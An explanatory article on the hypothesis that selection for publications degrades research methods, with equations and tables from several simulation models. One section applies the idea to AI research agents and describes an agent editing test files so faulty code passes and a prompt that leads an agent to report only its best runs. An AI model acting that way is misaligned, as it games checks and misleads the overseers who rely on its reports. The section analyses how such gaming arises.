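# The natural selection of bad science, and selection pressure on AI research agents

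## How selection can change research methods without anyone intending it

The natural selection of bad science is a hypothesis in metascience, the study of research itself. It holds that a field's methods can become less reliable over time even if no researcher cheats, slacks off or responds to career incentives. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) named the idea in *The natural selection of bad science* and borrowed its logic from evolutionary biology. Where hiring depends on publications, the next generation learns its habits from the people who published most. If some of those habits raise output by letting more errors through, the errors spread too.

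Long before the hypothesis was proposed, since at least the 1960s, critics have warned about studies too small to detect the effects they test for and about misread p-values (a p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect). Practice has changed little. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Smaldino considered three possible reasons: scientists may not understand good methods, some of them commit fraud, and academic incentives may spread bad practice through cultural evolution. He grants that incompetence and fraud both occur, but doubts that either fully explains the problem, because most scientists are clever people who want to find things out.

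### Darwin's three conditions in the laboratory

Natural selection does not need genes. Darwin's argument requires that individuals vary, that the variation affects survival or reproduction, and that offspring inherit it. In the version that biologists and philosophers cite most often, Richard Lewontin's from 1970, heredity amounts to a correlation between parents and offspring in what each contributes to later generations (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2007, *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*). Students can meet this weak condition without copying their supervisors exactly, as long as they work more like their supervisors than like scientists picked at random.

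Laboratory habits vary. One group fixes its analysis before it sees the data, while another tries several analyses and reports the one that worked. As evidence that publication counts affect careers, Smaldino and McElreath cite figures on junior evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organization, who had 12.5 publications on average in 2005 and 22 in 2013. In *Five Models of Science, Illustrating How Selection Shapes Methods*, Smaldino adds a study of more than 25,000 biomedical scientists, in which those who came to lead a laboratory had consistently published more than those who left academia.

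These figures show selection on output, but the hypothesis also requires that the careless habit cause the extra papers. Variants can reproduce at different rates by luck, and biologists call the resulting change drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry therefore includes in the principle a requirement that the variation itself cause the difference in reproduction.

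Research methods are inherited in two ways. Graduate students take a laboratory's habits with them when they start their own, and researchers elsewhere imitate prestigious groups, often without knowing anyone in them. Direct evidence on the first route is mixed. Krishna and Peter (2018), in *Questionable research practices in student final theses*, surveyed 207 psychology students and recent graduates. The students' own attitudes best predicted whether they had used questionable practices, but their beliefs about their supervisors' attitudes also predicted it. Such a survey cannot show whether students learned from their supervisors, sought out like-minded ones, or assumed that their supervisors agreed with them.

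Experiments have given less support. *Biomedical doctoral students' research practices when facing dilemmas* describes two randomized trials in which 630 PhD students read about a dilemma and chose between good practice and a detrimental one. Some also read that a postdoc had taken the bad option in a similar situation, or that a supervisor had not opposed it. On a scale from −5 (good practice) to +5 (detrimental practice), the postdoc's example shifted answers by 0.17 points and the supervisor's tolerance by 0.79, and both 95% confidence intervals included zero. The interval for the supervisor reached 1.94, so a sizeable influence remains possible, and reading a short vignette is a much weaker exposure than spending years in a laboratory. Yet 37% of the students who saw no bad example chose the detrimental practice anyway.

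### Selection and strategy

Giraffes with longer necks reached more food and left more offspring, so the average neck lengthened without any giraffe stretching its own. Smaldino and McElreath use this comparison to separate two ways a field's methods can change. In the first, strategy, researchers notice that quick, cheap studies lead to more papers and switch to them. In the second, selection, everyone keeps working as they were taught, but the researchers whose training happened to favor quick, cheap studies place more students in jobs. After twenty years, the results of the two may look the same.

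Honest mistakes can spread in this way too. A researcher who misunderstands a statistical test, and so finds positive results more often than the data warrant, gains an advantage without knowing it. Smaldino and McElreath observe that misunderstandings that damage careers are much less common, as one would expect if career success influenced which misunderstandings spread.

Deliberate strategy and selection probably both play a part. A cheat may invent a trick that honest people later pick up as normal procedure, and deliberate copying of successful laboratories speeds the whole process. Smaldino and McElreath assume that most researchers are doing their best, and concede that there isn't enough evidence to say how much each process contributes. The balance matters for reform because an appeal to integrity might persuade a researcher who games the system deliberately, but a scrupulous researcher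 who publishes less will also train fewer successors, so the appeal's effect will be lost when that researcher leaves the field. This is why Smaldino warns in the SPSP essay that metrics can do harm even when individuals are determined to ignore them.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s (reprinted in Campbell, 2011), holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell gives the example of teaching contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to pupils' test gains and taught them the answers to the test. He also describes Soviet nail factories, which made the largest nails when planners measured output by weight and the smallest when they measured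 it by number.

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities. FORRT's open scholarship glossary entry, *Goodhart’s Law*, cites that paper.

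Campbell's contractors knew what they were doing. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, show that nobody has to. They distinguish four mechanisms. The "adversarial" one requires another party with aims of its own, and the "causal" one an intervention by whoever uses the measure. The other two, "regressional" and "extremal", need only selection. In the extremal case, selection pushes into a range where the measure and the goal no longer go together as they used to. The regressional case is the simplest: let the measure *M* equal the goal *G* plus random noise,

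*M* = *G* + noise.

Selecting the candidates with the highest *M* favors both good candidates and lucky ones. If *G* and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of the difference between a selected candidate's *M* and the mean is due to luck.

Habits can build up from one generation of researchers to the next because, unlike luck, they can be inherited. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a measure with a second cause, *M* = *G* + *X* + noise, where *X* contributes to the score but is not part of the goal. If *X* is how lenient a researcher's threshold is for calling a result positive, and students inherit that threshold from their supervisors, each round of selection on *M* can push *X* a little higher. The scores then keep rising while *G* stays the same, or falls if raising *X* reduces it.

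### How a looser method produces more findings

Four quantities make this concrete. Power is the probability that a true hypothesis yields a positive result, and the false-positive rate is the probability that a false one does. The base rate is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. The false discovery rate is the share of positive results that are false, and it follows from the other three. With power *W*, false-positive rate *α* and base rate *b*,

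false discovery rate = *α*(1 − *b*) / [*α*(1 − *b*) + *Wb*].

Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. With power 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, they will get positive results, on average, for 8 of the 10 true hypotheses and 4.5 of the 90 false ones. That makes 12.5 positive results, of which 4.5, or 36%, are false. Many people expect 5% because they mistake the false-positive rate for the false discovery rate. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through the same calculation with 1,000 tests.

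Changing one quantity at a time shows how much each matters. Smaldino uses a power of 0.5 in his version of the count, and Dingledine (2018) goes down to 0.3 in *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*

| Power | False-positive rate | Base rate | True positives per 100 hypotheses | False positives per 100 hypotheses | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
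| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.5 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 40 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 | 18 | 69% |

The base rate is the weak point of any such calculation because nobody can measure it directly. *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'* objects to Colquhoun on this ground, arguing that if 55% of scientists' hypotheses are correct, the false discovery rate is about 5% and the alarm is misplaced. Smaldino and McElreath think the base rate could be 0.1 in some fields and expect it to be much lower in many others. The 36% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for science as a whole.

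The total number of positive results matters most for selection, because journals prefer to publish those. The laboratories in the first and last rows of the table have the same power and test equally good hypotheses, but the one in the last row lets false positives through four times as often. It gets 26 positive results where the stricter laboratory gets 12.5, and all of the additional 13.5 are false. A hiring committee that counts papers will prefer the looser laboratory. Peer reviewers may not catch the false positives, which are notoriously hard for them to spot. In the 2016 model, the looser laboratory has a further advantage because rigor (how well a method keeps false claims out of the reported findings) takes time.

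Low power reduces the number of positive results per study, but a laboratory can make up for this by running more studies, because small ones take less time. Smaldino and McElreath compiled 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011, and found a mean power of 0.24 to detect small effects, with no sign of improvement over the decades. Suppose a laboratory has that power, a false-positive rate of 0.05 and a base rate of 0.1. If it can run 200 studies in the time a better-powered rival needs for 100, it will collect 13.8 positive results to the rival's 12.5, and about 65% of its positive results will be false. The flat trend in power fits the selection hypothesis, but it would fit misunderstanding or deliberate corner-cutting equally well. Some of the studies were also presumably designed to detect larger effects, for which their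 power would have been higher.

### Research agents and development loops

Darwin's conditions are not limited to human scientists. A research agent is a language-model system that plans studies, writes and runs code, and reports results with little supervision. The model itself only produces text. The scaffold around it (the prompts, tools, memory and control code) makes the system an agent.

Developers usually improve an agent through a development loop, in which they change something, score the new version, keep it if it does better than the old one, and repeat. A person or a program can run this loop. The score may come from a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or from a judge who rates the agent's output. It serves as the fitness measure, as the publication count does for laboratories. Inheritance can be far more exact than among scientists, because a copied prompt is identical to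 the original except for any edits. What varies and what is inherited depend on the system.

Selection by developers can produce gaming, where the score rises without the achievement it stands for, even if no agent chose to game. Suppose a team compares thirty prompts for an agent that writes up its own experiments. One prompt happens to contain a phrase that leads the agent to repeat disappointing runs and report only the best. The judge sees only the write-up, so this prompt scores highest, and the team derives the next thirty prompts from it. The developers wanted better research and took the higher score as a sign of it, while the agent followed its prompt without aiming to deceive the judge.

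Halfway through a programming task, an agent may discover that it can edit the file containing the tests, and change it so that its faulty program passes. The agent is gaming a single task to get a better score. This differs from selection because it can happen even if the developers have never compared two versions of the scaffold.

Selection and an agent's own decision to game a test can also combine. If nobody notices the edited tests, a loop that keeps high scorers will keep agents prone to editing them, and what looks like one agent's decision is then partly a result of earlier selection. Researchers cannot detect that selection from a record of one task. They have to compare versions of the agent and find that gaming raised the scores of the versions developers kept, and that it persisted in the versions built from those.

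## The 2016 model: how rewarding publications lowers effort

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 labs to find out whether selection alone could make a field's methods worse. The labs never cheat or change their methods. The field changes only when a lab closes and a near copy of a successful lab replaces it.

The simulation extends a mathematical model from *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015), which found that the reliability of research depends most on the false-positive rate and the base rate. The 2016 model gives every lab the same base rate and adds selection on the methods that determine the false-positive rate.

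### How the simulated labs work

Each lab has a power, *W*, and an effort, *e*. Power covers the whole investigation, from study design to data interpretation, and not only the statistical test. A lab that keeps trying analyses until one gives a positive result can therefore have high power even if its samples are tiny. Effort, a number between 1 and 100, represents all the work that limits false positives. Careless research can be laborious too, so in a footnote to the preprint Smaldino and McElreath invite readers who dislike the word "effort" to substitute "rigor".

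Effort takes time. At each time step, a lab starts a new investigation with probability

*h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(*e*).

A lab with the minimum effort of 1 starts an investigation at every step, while a lab with the maximum of 100 does so at 60% of steps. In return for the lost time, effort lowers the false-positive rate:

*α* = *W* / [1 + (1 − *W*)*e*].

This formula also links false positives to power. A lab screening compounds for a new drug could avoid missing any good ones by declaring every compound effective, but then it would approve all the useless ones too. If it demands stronger evidence, it will approve fewer useless compounds but miss some good ones whose effects are weak. Only more or better data can ease this trade-off, and effort includes the work of collecting them.

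In the model, one in ten of the new hypotheses that labs test is true. Journals accept every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each paper earns its lab one point.

After all the labs have had their turn, the program picks ten at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again and copies the one with the most points. The copy starts with no points and inherits its parent's power and effort, except that each trait has a 1% chance of a random change. The change is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 for power and 1 for effort. All 100 labs begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, so these changes are the only source of variation.

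Since one lab in a hundred closes at each step, a lab lasts 100 steps on average. Older labs have had more time to collect points, so they are copied more often. Smaldino and McElreath consider this realistic, given the influence of established scientists. But age does not affect how fast a lab collects points, so in the long run selection favors the methods that collect points fastest.

### A careful lab and a careless one

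The expected number of papers per step is the chance that a lab starts an investigation multiplied by the chance that the result is positive:

papers per step = *h* × [*bW* + (1 − *b*)*α*],

where *b* is the base rate. The figures in this subsection are a calculation from the model's equations, not output from the simulation. They compare a careful lab, with an effort of 75, and a careless one, with an effort of 15. Smaldino and McElreath used the same two levels for a comparison of their own. Their article printed them as 0.75 and 0.15, an error that Smaldino and McElreath (2023) put right in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*.

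Both labs have a power of 0.8. The careful lab has a false-positive rate of 0.05 and starts an investigation at 62.5% of steps. It publishes 0.625 × (0.08 + 0.045), or about 0.078 papers per step, and 36% of them are false. The careless lab has a false-positive rate of 0.2 and starts an investigation at 76.5% of steps. It publishes 0.765 × (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.199 papers per step, and 69% of them are false. The careless lab publishes about 2.5 times as many papers, mostly because it gets more false positives, since it runs only 1.2 times as many investigations.

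| Effort | Chance of starting an investigation | False-positive rate | True findings per 100 steps | False findings per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 40 | 0.680 | 0.09 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 50% |
| 15 | 0.765 | 0.20 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.860 | 0.40 | 6.9 | 31.0 | 82% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.67 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The number of true findings also rises as effort falls, because a careless lab tests more hypotheses and is just as good at recognizing the true ones. The harm comes from the false findings published alongside them, because readers cannot tell which papers to believe.

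Over 100 steps, a careless lab would out-publish a careful one about 99% of the time. Selection in the simulation rarely acts on such a large difference, because a typical change moves effort by only about 1. A lab with an effort of 74 publishes 0.6% more than one with 75, which comes to a twentieth of a paper over an average lifetime, so luck usually determines which of the two has more points. The advantage grows as effort falls, so selection lowers a field's effort more strongly when it is already low. Going from 15 to 14 adds 4.5% to a lab's output, and going from 2 to 1 adds 22%.

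### Two runs without replication

Smaldino and McElreath first left out replication, so that labs tested only new hypotheses. They ran each version of the simulation 50 times, for a million steps each, and averaged the results.

In one version they held effort at 75 and let power evolve. Power rose to 1, and the false-positive rate rose with it, until every investigation produced a positive result. The formula for *α* explains why. When *W* is 1, the term (1 − *W*)*e* vanishes and *α* is 1 as well, whatever the effort. Nothing stops selection before that point because a lab's chance of a positive result always increases with its power. The slope,

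*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 + *e*) / [1 + (1 − *W*)*e*]²,

is positive for every possible value of *W*.

The publication rate rises faster as power approaches 1. By the model's equations, a lab with an effort of 75 publishes 7.8 papers per 100 steps at a power of 0.8, 11.6 at 0.9 and 38 at 0.99. At a power of 1 it publishes 62.5, one for every investigation it starts, and 90% of them are false. The research has added no information, because 90% of the hypotheses were already false before testing.

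Smaldino and McElreath call this case unrealistic because no research group could get away with confirming every hypothesis. They point out that institutions can measure at least some aspects of power, such as sample size, and could require labs to keep power high. False positives are much harder for a reviewer to spot.

They therefore held power at 0.8 in the other version and let effort evolve. Effort fell, while the false-positive rate and the false discovery rate rose. *The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O’Connor and Smaldino, 2022) describes the result as a rapid fall to the minimum, which is the last row of the table. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, and the final values of both runs matched the originals to within 1%. When Smaldino and McElreath added replication,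 with heavy penalties for labs whose findings failed to replicate, effort fell more slowly but still reached the minimum.

"Rapid" here is relative to the length of a run. A million steps cover about 10,000 average lab lifetimes, or 300,000 years if one lifetime stood for a thirty-year career. The steps are not meant as calendar time. Real students may depart from their supervisors' habits by more than one point in a hundred, and deliberate copying would speed up change further. The simulation shows the direction in which selection pushes, but it cannot be used to predict how much a real field would change in fifty years.

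### Statistical power since 1960

Smaldino and McElreath looked for evidence from real research in 44 reviews of statistical power, which show no improvement between 1960 and 2011. The psychologist Jacob Cohen complained in 1962 that most psychology studies were too small, and his paper was widely cited. If researchers had been free to act on such advice, power should have risen in the following decades.

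Twenty-five of the reviews came from two earlier meta-analyses, and Smaldino and McElreath found the other 19 among papers that cited one of those meta-analyses. In these reviews, a small effect is a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between the averages of two groups (*d* = 0.2). Mean power to detect it was 0.24, and the year of publication explained only about a tenth of one percent of the variation between reviews (*R*² = 0.00097).

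Cohen's advice requires a lab to recruit about five times as many participants for every study, which might have discouraged researchers from following it. By the usual approximation, an experiment with two groups needs about 79 people in each to reach a power of 0.24 for an effect of this size, and about 393 in each to reach 0.8.

Flat power fits the selection hypothesis, but power in the model is not the same quantity as power in the reviews. In the simulation, power either rises to 1 or stays at 0.8, and it never falls to 0.24. Smaldino and McElreath connect the two by supposing that researchers make up for small samples with flexible analysis, which keeps their chance of a positive result high but also produces false positives. On that reading, low statistical power is a sign of low effort. The reviews did not measure false-positive rates, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

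Timing is another difficulty for the model. Effort in the simulation starts high and declines, whereas statistical power was already low in 1960 and stayed low. That pattern fits the model if selection had already caused most of the decline by 1960, but it fits equally well if the field never had high standards.

Smaldino and McElreath also consider how power might rise for a while and then fall back. If better-powered studies produced more null results, which journals tend to reject, labs with lower-powered studies would regain their advantage. But at the same significance threshold, a larger study of the same hypothesis is more likely to give a positive result, so the argument works only if large studies rule out other ways of getting one, such as flexible analysis.

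The data also have limits. The reviews cover different fields, so a fall in one could hide a rise in another. Reviewers who cite a famous paper on low power may be especially likely to study fields where power is low. On the other hand, the reviews cover published work, most of which found an effect, and Smaldino and McElreath think this may have made power look higher than it was. They call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

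A more direct test would be to follow individual labs over time and see whether the less rigorous ones place more students in research jobs and whether those students work the same way. Six years after the model appeared, Wu and colleagues wrote that evolutionary models of science had led to relatively little new empirical work.

### Is the result built in?

*What do we learn from formal models of bad science*, a talk at the Philosophy of Science Association's 2022 meeting, lists the 2016 model among several that attribute poor replicability to scientists' incentives. According to the abstract, each has at least one of three flaws: its assumptions are empirically dubious, its results are "transparently baked into the formal set-up", or it is ad hoc and not robust. The speaker, who had earlier reviewed the empirical evidence on incentives and found it weak, concludes that incentives play only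 a partial role.

The criticism that the results are built into the model is fair for the two runs without replication. In the equations, lower effort leads to more investigations and more positive results, so it must also lead to more papers. Smaldino and McElreath themselves note that the rise of power to 1 is easy to prove. Their stated aim was to check the logic of the argument, since an explanation that fails even in theory cannot be right. A model with a predictable outcome can serve that purpose, but it cannot be evidence that real labs behave the same way.

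The equations can be used to find out which assumptions the result needs. Smaldino and McElreath believe that their interpretation holds if negative results are harder to publish, if lower effort lets a lab produce more, or both. The two-lab calculation can be repeated without one or both of these conditions.

| Publication of negative results | Does effort slow a lab down? | Careless lab's papers for each paper from the careful lab |
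|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | 2.5 |
| Never | No | 2.1 |
| Always, with full credit | Yes | 1.2 |
| Always, with full credit | No | 1.0 |

"The natural selection of bad science" claims that either condition is enough to give the careless lab an advantage. This is correct, although the advantage is small when it comes only from speed. The result of the run in which power evolved is less robust. Effort is constant in that run, so all labs work at the same speed. If journals accepted negative results for full credit, every lab would publish 62.5 papers per 100 steps whatever its power. Selection would then favor no particular level of power, and power would drift.

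Smaldino and McElreath did not carry out a full sensitivity analysis, which would vary the parameters systematically to check whether the results hold. They tested only one base rate, one number of labs and one value for how much effort slows research, though they report that the outcome is the same whenever more effort means fewer investigations. Changing the base rate cannot reverse the direction of selection on effort, but it does change the strength. If half of all tested hypotheses were true, the careless lab would publish 1.4 times as much as the careful one instead of 2.5 times. The rule for choosing parent labs matters little, according to Kohrt and colleagues, who cite a later model in which labs reproduced in proportion to their points, with similar results.

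### Small samples and peer review

The assumption that effort does not affect power is harder to defend. In ordinary signal detection, cleaner data help a researcher recognize true effects as well as reject false ones, so a lab that cut its effort would lose power. Smaldino and McElreath reply that researchers often choose their analysis after seeing the data, which lets them keep finding effects in poor data. They admit that the independence of effort and power is only a "narrative convenience" for studies whose analysis is fixed in advance.

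Careless labs can save effort in more than one way, but in the model, running small studies is not enough by itself to make a lab publish more than a careful one. A lab that runs studies with a power of 0.24 but never bends its analysis, so that its false-positive rate stays at 0.05, has to work more than 1.8 times as fast as the careful lab to publish more. Even cutting effort from 75 to 1 makes a lab only 1.6 times as fast.

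Small studies may well benefit researchers outside the model, since five small studies that together use the resources of one large study would yield about 2.8 times as many positive results. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process* summarizes a separate model by Higginson and Munafò, in which research groups do best for themselves if they spend most of their effort on novel results and run small studies with a power of 10% to 40%. That model is more directly relevant to the reviews of statistical power than the 2016 model is.

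Peer review is missing from the simulation too. If reviewers caught half of all false positives, the careless lab would still publish twice as much as the careful one. Even if they caught every false positive, it would publish 1.2 times as much, because it also produces more true findings. That last figure depends on the assumption that carelessness does not reduce power. If carelessness also made a lab miss true effects, the careful lab could publish more under perfect review. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) presents a later model that adds better peer review and the publication of negative results.

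Journals could instead set stricter rules. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post about the paper asked why journals could not simply require a power of 0.8 and pre-registration (a public analysis plan, filed before the data come in) and go on rewarding quantity. The second run held power at 0.8 and effort still fell, so in the model a power requirement alone is not enough. The model does not include pre-registration, which might work better because it targets flexible analysis. Another commenter doubted that anyone can judge a study's quality without the raw data and the protocol. The same commenter recalled that the first people to use published quality guidelines seemed to be researchers with poor studies, who learned from the guidelines what to claim.

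### Papers as the measure of success

Gelman liked the paper's general message but not the way it divides hypotheses into true and false. He would prefer a model in which effects vary in size, as they do in most of the social sciences. A treatment may, for example, help some people a little and others not at all. Smaldino replied in the comments that he also found the division unsatisfying and had used it as a rhetorical device. Gelman expected other kinds of models to lead to similar conclusions.

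He also objects to the fitness measure, because he thinks researchers compete for total impact rather than for the number of papers. In his view, almost anyone would rather have one paper in a top journal than five in lesser ones. Smaldino and McElreath had considered this, and argue that prestigious journals would add selection for surprising results, which are more likely to be false. That seems plausible, but it is a different mechanism. A lab that needs one spectacular finding gains less from working quickly, and the 2016 equations don't show what would happen to its effort.

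Hugh Desmond, in a paper for *Philosophy of Science*, criticizes models that treat scientists as maximizers of credit, including the 2016 model, because they cannot explain why scientists trust each other's claims by default. That description fits models in which researchers choose the strategy that earns the most credit, but the simulated labs do not choose their strategies. A lab with an effort of 75 keeps it even while its rivals publish more. Default trust would help selection lower effort, since colleagues who trust a paper's claims will not notice how it was produced.

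Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that the importance of a topic, the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues affect careers as well as the number of papers, and that in some fields these may be enough to keep standards up. It is difficult to judge from replication studies how far effort has fallen in real fields. According to the site Replication Index, Tyner and colleagues (2026) replicated only about half of the originally significant claims they tested. In the model, where a tenth of tested hypotheses are true, the equations imply that careful labs would replicate 53% of findings at the start of a run and 14% once effort had reached the minimum. If half of the hypotheses were true, they would replicate 46% even at minimum effort. The replication rate alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a rigorous field with mostly wrong hypotheses from a careless one with better hypotheses.

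In the simulation, labs cannot influence the quality of their hypotheses. A lab that spent an extra year on theory would lose time without raising its base rate above 0.1. Wu and colleagues report that when Stewart and Plotkin let labs invest in theory, selection favored good science under a wide range of conditions.

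## The rival model: when selection for publications favors good science

In the 2016 model, one in ten hypotheses a lab tests is true, however hard the lab works. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let effort raise that share. A lab that reads widely, or builds a formal theory of the system it studies, can discard unlikely hypotheses before spending time on them. Labs still compete on publications, and journals still reject negative results about new hypotheses, but in this model effort can rise and stay high.

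### Effort that improves the hypotheses

Let *b*₀ be the share of true hypotheses available to a lab that makes the minimum effort of 1, and *b*₁ the share it approaches as its effort grows without limit. A lab with effort *e* then has a base rate of

P(T) = [*b*₀ + *b*₁(*e* − 1)] / *e*.

With *b*₀ = 0.01 and *b*₁ = 0.25, only 1% of the hypotheses tested at minimum effort are true. The share rises to 13% at an effort of 2 and almost 23% at an effort of 10, so most of the gain comes at low effort.

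Stewart and Plotkin also rewrote the formulas for positive results. They call the overall quality of a lab's techniques its efficacy, *V*, to distinguish it from power. Their formulas for power, P(+|T), and the false-positive rate, P(+|F), are

P(+|T) = *Ve* / [1 + *γ*(*e* − 1)]

P(+|F) = (*V*/*θ*) × [1 + (*θ* − 1)*e*] / [1 + (*θ* − *V*)(*e* − 1)].

Greater efficacy raises both rates. Effort lowers the false-positive rate, and if *γ* is above 1 it lowers power too, because a stricter lab also dismisses some real effects. As effort grows, the false-positive rate of a lab with perfect efficacy approaches 1/*θ*, the technical limit, which is the lowest rate that the field's methods allow. With *θ* = 25 the limit is 4%, and a lab with perfect efficacy reaches 7.8% at an effort of only 2.

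The limit matters because efficacy evolves to 1. Power also evolved to 1 in the 2016 model, and every hypothesis then came out positive regardless of effort. In the new equations, this happens only at minimum effort. When Stewart and Plotkin set *θ* and *γ* to 1, which nearly restores the 2016 formulas, bad science evolved even though labs could still work to find better hypotheses. If every test gives a positive result, a lab gains no papers by choosing better hypotheses. The optimistic result therefore depends on both changes to the model.

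### Three simulated fields

Stewart and Plotkin simulated 100 labs without replication, setting *θ* to 25. From time to time, the program picked two labs at random and let one adopt the other's methods. The lab was more likely to do so if the other's average payoff was higher. Using the average instead of the total removed the advantage that older labs had in the 2016 simulation. Random changes moved effort by 1 and efficacy by at most 0.01.

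The results are averages of 1,000 runs for each of three fields. In two of them, the share of true hypotheses was fixed, at 1% in one and 25% in the other, however much effort labs made. In both, effort fell to the minimum and labs ended up calling every hypothesis true. Effort rose only in the third field, where labs had to work to raise the share from 1% toward 25%. There, power stayed high and the false-positive rate settled close to the 4% limit.

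The equations show why, and the table gives values calculated from them rather than simulation output. The calculation assumes perfect efficacy, *γ* = 1, *θ* = 25 and no replication, and that effort takes as much time as it does in the 2016 model.

| Effort | Papers per step, 1% of hypotheses true | Papers per step, 25% true | Papers per step, share rises with effort | Share of papers false where effort improves hypotheses |
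|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.290 | 0.186 | 34% |
| 7 | 0.047 | 0.237 | 0.210 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.227 | 0.208 | 13% |

When effort doesn't affect the share of a lab's hypotheses that are true, every cut in effort raises the lab's output, as in the 2016 model. Cutting effort from 7 to 6 raises output by about 4% if 1% of the hypotheses are true and by 2% if 25% are. When effort increases the share that are true, the same cut lowers output by about 0.2%. The lab then tests more false hypotheses and is still strict enough to reject most of them, so it has fewer results to publish.

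### Two stable states

Under the table's assumptions, a lab that works for its hypotheses publishes one paper per step at minimum effort. As effort increases, output falls steeply to about 0.184 papers per step near an effort of 1.7, rises to 0.210 at 7, and then declines slowly. A field that starts above 1.7 will therefore tend to move toward 7, while one that starts below 1.7 will fall to the minimum. Selection works against small departures from either state.

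Yet a lab at minimum effort publishes almost five times as much as a lab at an effort of 7. High effort survives only because labs that gradually reduced their effort would have to pass through a range where they publish less. To come out ahead in one step, a lab would have to cut its effort from 7 to below about 1.3. Students who inherit nearly all of their supervisor's habits will seldom make so large a change, but a developer could make it in a single edit to a research agent's scaffold. A researcher who notices how much careless labs publish can also copy them deliberately.

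Selection also holds effort near 7 only weakly. Any effort level from 5 to 9 gives output within 1% of the local maximum, so labs will drift within that range by chance.

A more serious weakness is that a single number, *e*, stands for two kinds of work. In the model, a lab that develops its hypotheses carefully automatically tests them strictly too. Real researchers can develop an excellent theory and then try one analysis after another until one supports it. If the two were separate traits, selection would favor lax testing again, because for any given set of hypotheses a higher false-positive rate means more papers. Rigor survives in this model because it is tied to careful hypothesis development, which increases output. How often the two go together in real labs is an empirical question.

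### What the better state requires

A field can sustain high effort only if its methods are good enough. With *b*₀ = 0.01, *b*₁ = 0.25 and no replication, Stewart and Plotkin found that high effort is stable only if the technical limit on false positives is at most 0.08. Above that, a lab that relaxes its standards gains more from extra false positives than it loses by testing worse hypotheses. The assumptions behind the table give the same threshold. If better theory lets effort raise the share of true hypotheses toward 50%, high effort remains stable with a limit above 0.1.

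Replication also helps. When labs spent 1% of their investigations repeating published work, fields with still higher technical limits could sustain high effort. In this analysis, a lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it earned from a new paper. In a separate simulation, theory alone could not prevent effort from collapsing, but effort rose once a tenth of investigations were replications. (The preprint gives this field a technical limit of 0.04, the same as for the field that prospered without replication, so one of the two values is presumably a misprint.) Where labs had no way to improve their hypotheses, replication did not keep effort high.

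These results assume that something keeps replication going. When Stewart and Plotkin let the replication rate evolve, it dropped to zero in their mathematical analysis, but in finite simulations it settled at about 10% as long as labs could work for better hypotheses. High replication rates could push a field back to minimum effort.

The preprint condenses its analysis into four rules. The first is to develop a robust theoretical framework, which lets labs tell strong hypotheses from weak ones if they put work into it. That work is essential, because a theory that gave every lab good hypotheses without it would recreate the simulated field in which 25% of hypotheses were true and effort collapsed anyway. The second rule is not to rely on replication alone. The third is that different fields have different needs, since better methods can partly make up for mediocre theory. Finally, Stewart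 and Plotkin warn that bad science is always a danger. This warning has the firmest mathematical basis of the four, because minimum effort is stable for any values of the other parameters as long as a new result is rewarded at least as much as a replication.

### Selection for risk, caution or a sponsor's interests

Hiring can select for traits other than rigor. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, used the 2016 scheme of closing and copying labs to study whether it favors cautious or ambitious research. About half of the 100 labs start out conservative. Their projects succeed 80% of the time, and each success earns one unit of credit, which stands for rewards such as fame, citations and awards. The other labs take risks and earn between 2 and 20 units per success, depending on the run. They always succeed less often than conservative labs, and between a quarter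 and a half of them never succeed.

Risk-taking did better than its average payoff would suggest. In one set of runs, risk-takers earned 10 units per success, for an expected 0.5 units per round, compared with 0.8 for conservative labs. Yet the two types took over equally often. The program copies the most successful lab in a random sample, and among the top labs, risk-takers with high success rates outnumber conservative labs. The many risk-takers who fail have little effect, because the program doesn't copy average labs either.

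Larger samples, which represent fiercer competition for jobs, helped risk-takers even more. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested that competition makes science more conservative. That may be true of individual scientists' choices, but O'Connor argues that selection can favor risk-taking at the same time. The model leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish something within a few years to get a job at all, which favors caution.

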